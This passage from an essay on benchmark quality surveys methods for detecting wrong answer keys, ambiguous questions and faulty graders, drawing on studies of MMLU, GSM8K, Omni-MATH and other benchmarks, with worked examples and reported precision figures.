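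A stricter rule requires many models to agree on the same answer. In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder applied it to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, as reported in EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). Twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI answered 5,406 of the questions. On 69 of these, all twelve chose the same answer, and it differed from the key.

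The researchers could settle 63 of the 69 disputed questions, and the answer key was wrong on all 63. The models were right on 61 of them. Of the other two, one had no fully correct option, and on the other the experts chose an option that neither the key nor the models had given. One disputed question asked what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports an entertainment system from China. According to the answer key, both fall. The models correctly answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, since the purchase raises consumption by the same amount that it lowers net exports.

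*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) had already introduced MMLU-Redux, a version of MMLU that experts rechecked by hand. The experts found errors ranging from copying mistakes, where the source gave B and MMLU gave C, to questions that lacked necessary context. Islam and colleagues cite the paper's estimate that 6.5% of MMLU's questions have errors. MMLU-Redux had already dealt with 34 of the 69 disputes, and Yue and Vance found 29 more wrong answer keys among the other 35.

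This overlap also measures recall. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 of the 5,406 answer keys, and the twelve models unanimously rejected the original key in only 34 of those cases (40%). If unanimous rejection catches 40% of all wrong keys, the 63 found this way imply a total of about 158, or 2.9% of the questions. The real number could well be higher, because the errors that human reviewers notice are probably easier than average for models to notice too.

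The unanimity rule misses so many wrong keys because a question escapes flagging if even one model gives the keyed answer. A model may make the same mistake as the key, or it may have memorised the key, since MMLU has been public for years. A looser rule, such as ten models out of twelve, would catch more wrong keys but send more sound questions to the experts.

No rule of this kind can catch an error that every model shares with the key. If all twelve models treat 2100 as a leap year, they will all give our writer's answer, that the guest stays four nights, and the question will look easy. Models do share errors. In *Shared Imagination* (2025), one model wrote multiple-choice questions about invented things and another answered them. The second model often picked the answer that the first had marked as correct, especially when the two came from the same family.

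Because models share training, a large panel also has fewer independent votes than it has models. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long sequences of software calls, flags any group of tasks that all 19 of its models failed on every attempt. If those 19 failures were independent, the chance that another model would pass at least once in five attempts could still be as high as 14.6%. But the models came from only about seven separate training pipelines, and counting pipelines instead of models raises that limit to 34.8%. The paper treats the flag as a reason to look for a fault, not as proof of one.

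Most failures are model errors. Kim and colleagues attributed only 342 of the 5,808 wrong responses (6%) on their three source benchmarks to defective questions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistics exams, reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly and found two wrong answer keys. The remaining questions were hard, depended on an image, or referred to another question that the model couldn't see.

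### Patterns across many models

A count of failures doesn't show which models failed. Suppose five strong models and five weak ones answer two hotel questions. Four strong models and one weak one match the answer key on the first question, while one strong model and four weak ones match it on the second, which is set in 2100. Both questions have five failures, but model strength correlates positively with matching the key on the first (0.6) and negatively on the second (−0.6). Strong models shouldn't fail a question that weak ones pass, so the second key is worth checking.

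One prompt in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, uses Australian slang to ask for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird" who runs a technology company. The prompt is meant to test whether a model will write a harmful stereotype of a woman. Models that didn't know the slang wrote about actual birds and scored better than models that understood it.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical basis for this kind of flag. It starts from the common practice of summarising a model by its average score. If the average captures everything that matters about a model, a single ability must underlie the results, and a model with more of it must have a better chance on every question. Models that pass one question should then be more likely to pass any other. If models that pass a question are instead less likely to pass the others,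 either the question is bad or the average score misses something that matters.

The assumption can fail even when nothing is wrong with the questions. If a mostly mathematical test includes a few questions on Thai customs, models that are good at one subject may be poor at the other, so sound questions about customs will look suspicious.

Truong and colleagues tested three measures of this signal's strength on GSM8K, where earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid. All three found invalid questions faster than simpler methods, but each missed some that the others caught. On nine benchmarks, reviewers then examined the 50 most suspicious questions, and in the best case 84% of these had real flaws. The GSM8K reviewer found 16 bad questions that the earlier revision had missed.

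The method also finds faults that nobody could see by reading the question. One GSM8K problem gives its prices as $0.25 and $0.50, but the grader accepted "$7" as the total and rejected "$7.00". Models that used two decimal places, as the question does, were marked wrong.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied a related method to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, using answers from 114 models. They estimated each model's overall ability, then fitted two curves to each item's results. On one curve, an extremely able model would always match the answer key, and on the other it never would. If the second curve fits better, the item is suspect.

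This method flagged 874 items. Among the 200 most suspicious, 95% had wrong labels, excluding items with no single best answer. Of all the flagged items, 81% had a wrong label or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the approximately 18,000 other items. The method therefore missed roughly 550 bad items and found only a little over half of the total, even with 114 models.

These rates depend on GPT-5.4's judgement of which labels were wrong, a problem Land and Bikel acknowledge. When they took GPT-5.4 out of the panel, precision among the top 100 items stayed at 98%, but the other models may share its biases. They also read the top items themselves and found that GPT-5.4 was often right but sometimes defended a label that was a matter of opinion.

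Few teams have results from 114 models. Land and Bikel therefore repeated the analysis with smaller panels and compared it with a simple rule that counts how many of the ten strongest models disagree with the key:

| Models in the panel | Precision in the top 100, fitted curves | Precision in the top 100, ten strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| 114 | 98% | 89% |
| 57 | 97% | 88% |
| 29 | 90% | 86% |
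| 15 | 85% | 85% |
| 7 | 71% | 75% |

A builder with 15 models or fewer may as well count disagreements. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, which is practical for a famous benchmark but not for an unreleased one.

Checks based on response patterns can miss shared errors too. Land and Bikel had to set aside 1,685 items on which every generative model gave the same answer, because an item with no variation in answers has no pattern to analyze. On most of these items, all the models matched the key. The method can also flag a sound item if weak models guess at random while strong ones all choose the same plausible wrong answer.

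The flags were much more common where a mechanical rule had produced the labels. In the hard chat section of RM-Bench, a test of how well models judge responses, the method flagged 32% of the items. The preferred response there is short and correct, and the other is long and detailed but has an error the builders planted. A strong model may reasonably prefer the detailed response if the error is small. The method flagged fewer than 1% of the items on multiple-choice versions of two mathematics benchmarks.

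Builders may want to keep a record of the bad labels they find, because a model that matches many of them may have trained on the answer key or on data that its developers had tuned to the benchmark. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model built for judging responses, matched 78% of the labels that the method had flagged as wrong, while similar models matched 38%.

### Ratings by models alone

Some builders leave the whole check to models. In *SPM-Bench* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote 2,703 questions about microscope images from physics papers. Four other models then rated a sample of 200 from 1 to 5 on accuracy, clarity and other qualities. The researchers take the high ratings as strong evidence that the questions are near expert quality. They report an overall average of 4.08, although the averages they list for the four models have a mean of about 4.3.

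An average rating is hard to turn into an error rate. If a rater gave 5 to every question with a correct answer key and 1 to every other question, GPT-5.5's average of 4.03 for answer correctness would mean that 24% of the keys were wrong, and Qwen 3.6 Max's average of 4.81 would mean that 5% were. Real raters use the whole scale, so neither figure is an estimate, but the two models clearly applied different standards or disagreed about which answers were correct. Qwen 3.6 Max, the most generous rater, came from Alibaba, where the benchmark's builders work.

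GPT-5.5 gave the harshest ratings and also did badly on the test, getting 55% of the answers exactly right, compared with 79% for Claude Opus 4.7. Xiao and colleagues suspect that its developers had made it more cautious. It may also have less knowledge of microscopy, or some of its answers may have been marked wrong because the answer key was wrong. An expert could find out by answering a few dozen of the questions it missed.

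Guo tested model raters against known answers, though with photos instead of text. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol judged whether ImageNet labels were wrong, and a label was flagged only if both judged it wrong. On random photos, this rule caught 47% of the wrong labels, and 68% of the labels it flagged were wrong. On photos that classifiers had failed on, it caught 68% of the wrong labels, and 86% of the labels it flagged were wrong.

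The same two models flagged 4% of the labels in ImageNet-A, the hard set whose photos people had picked by hand. A person who labelled 140 of the photos without seeing the models' verdicts found 14 wrong labels (10%), only one of which the models had caught. Guo had also tried to correct the 4% using the models' error rates on other photos, but this gave between 0% and 3%, well below the person's 10%. A team therefore can't assume that its raters will do as well on one kind of item as they did on another.

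*From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical exam questions, also used only models but designed the check more carefully. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 612 answer keys. The four leading models had disagreed on 445 of the questions, all twelve models in the study had answered another 107 incorrectly, and the other 60 were random questions that all twelve had answered correctly. The reviewer wasn't told which group a question came from or shown any other model's answer, and it chose its own answer before judging the key. It raised 136 flags. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, examined each flag and rejected 11.

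The results suggest that different kinds of disagreement point to different faults. Where the leading models disagreed, 60 of 445 flags (13%) were upheld, 39 of them for ambiguity and only 4 for a wrong key. On 94 of the questions that no model had answered correctly, at least eight models chose the same option and the key was different. Flags were upheld on 59 of those 94 questions (63%). The remaining figures imply that flags were upheld on at most 6 of the 60 questions that every model had passed, so the reviewers weren't objecting to everything. But nobody with medical training confirmed any of these verdicts.

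### Faulty questions and faulty graders

When a model disagrees with the answer key, the fault may lie with the question or the grading rather than with the model or the key. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) tried to separate bad questions from bad grading in Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad problems, and called their revised set Omni-MATH-2.

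A mathematician read every problem twice, checking whether it could be solved and whether a grader could verify the answer. The team edited 647 problems (14.6%) and marked 247 as unsuitable for ordinary grading because the problems required a proof, an estimate or an image, or had a more serious fault. One problem was to find the perimeter of a figure that wasn't included. GPT-5 replied that it needed the figure, and the grader marked the reply wrong.

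After setting those problems aside, the team graded the same responses with both GPT-5 mini and Omni-Judge, the grader that came with the original benchmark. The two graders disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians examined 100 of these. Excluding cases where the problem was faulty, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the disagreements they examined, usually because it didn't recognise that two expressions were equal.

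These mistakes affected some models much more than others. On the hardest problems, Omni-Judge scored one model 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did, and another about 4 points higher. With GPT-5 mini as the grader, Gemini 3 Pro moved into first place.

The disputes also exposed 14 faulty problems that had passed the mathematician's two readings. Eleven had wrong or incomplete reference answers, which the readings hadn't covered. The other three had ambiguous statements, which the readings should have caught, but the ambiguity became clear only when someone tried to solve the problem.

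In one of the 14, a solver had to find all pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer lists four pairs. GPT-5 gave a general condition that allows more, including 9 and 2, which work because 17 divides 85. GPT-5 mini marked this better answer wrong because it had instructions to treat the reference as correct. Omni-Judge, usually the worse grader, accepted it.

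Grading is much easier when the answer is a whole number. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of Korean university entrance problems in mathematics, compared its model grader with a simple matching program on 70,431 responses to problems with whole-number answers. The two agreed on 99.31% of them. In most of the 483 disagreements, the model accepted an answer that the program rejected. The comparison leaves out another quarter of the responses, the messiest ones, because the program couldn't extract a final answer from them.

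### When models help correct the key

If experts recheck only the questions where models' answers differ from the answer key, the key may shift towards the models' answers, even if the experts never make a mistake.

Suppose a test has 900 questions with correct keys and 100 with wrong ones. Models A and B each answer 810 of the first group correctly. On the other 100, each gives the right answer to 60 and makes the same mistake as the key on 40. Each model is right on 87% of the questions but scores 85%. Experts then recheck every question on which A disagrees with the key, and they correct 60 keys. A now scores 91%. If B's mistakes are independent of A's, B scores only about 86%, because it got 24 of the repaired questions wrong and still loses points for right answers on some of the 40 questions whose keys remain wrong.

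Although every correction was right, A now leads an equally good model by almost five points. Removing the 60 questions instead of correcting them would leave A about 2.6 points ahead. If the experts recheck questions on which *either* model disagrees with the key, both models score 88.6%, which is closer to their true accuracy.

The corrections by Nahum and colleagues had a similar effect. GPT-4, which had helped flag the labels, rose from 0.81 to 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect. DeBERTa, a small classifier trained on the original kind of labels, fell from 0.84 to 0.80 and from second place to eighth out of nine. The corrected labels may well be better, and DeBERTa may have learned the errors in the old ones. But the experts rechecked only labels that the models disagreed with, so the corrections could only raise those models' scores as a group. GPT-4o, which hadn't helped flag labels,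 also gained, but it is closely related to GPT-4 and probably gives many of the same answers.

The evidence from MMLU is more reassuring. Human reviewers had found 34 of the wrong keys before Yue and Vance ran their models, so at least half of those corrections don't depend on the models' answers. In 2 of the 63 settled cases, the experts also rejected an answer that all twelve models had given. Two cases are few, but they suggest that the experts were judging the questions for themselves.

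Some safeguards limit what experts see before they form a judgment. KLEAR's reviewers judged each draft before seeing the model's list of facts, and the engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Pro formed a first opinion from the task alone. In *HLE-Verified*, two teams of experts proposed repairs independently, although models suggested repairs too. These safeguards don't help find errors that appear in both the models' answers and the answer key. People can find these errors only by solving a random sample of the questions that the models passed.

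### What builders report

Readers can judge a check only if the builders say how they ran it. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets, looking at how each team managed its annotators, measured agreement, settled disputes and validated the result. Most teams did this well, but the effort in 30% of the papers was subpar. Teams often misused agreement statistics and miscalculated error rates, the figures readers are most likely to rely on.

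Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only about 16% used statistical tests to compare models. Without such a test, a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead is larger than the effect of a few incorrect answer keys. Both reviews mostly cover work from before models were good enough to check difficult answer keys, so they don't show how many builders now use model disagreement or response patterns to find bad instances.

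Checklists are meant to make such reporting routine. Bean and colleagues offer one for benchmarks in general, and Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for tests of agents. The latter covers whether only agents with the tested ability can succeed, whether the grader's verdict matches real success, and whether the builders disclose known problems. Applying it to CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on vulnerable software, reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33%.

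A builder could still satisfy many such lists by stating that two experts reviewed every question, whether those experts spent half an hour solving each one or five minutes reading it. The builder would inform readers better by reporting how many questions the experts solved without the answer key, how many keys they overturned, and what they found in a random sample of questions that had raised no suspicion.
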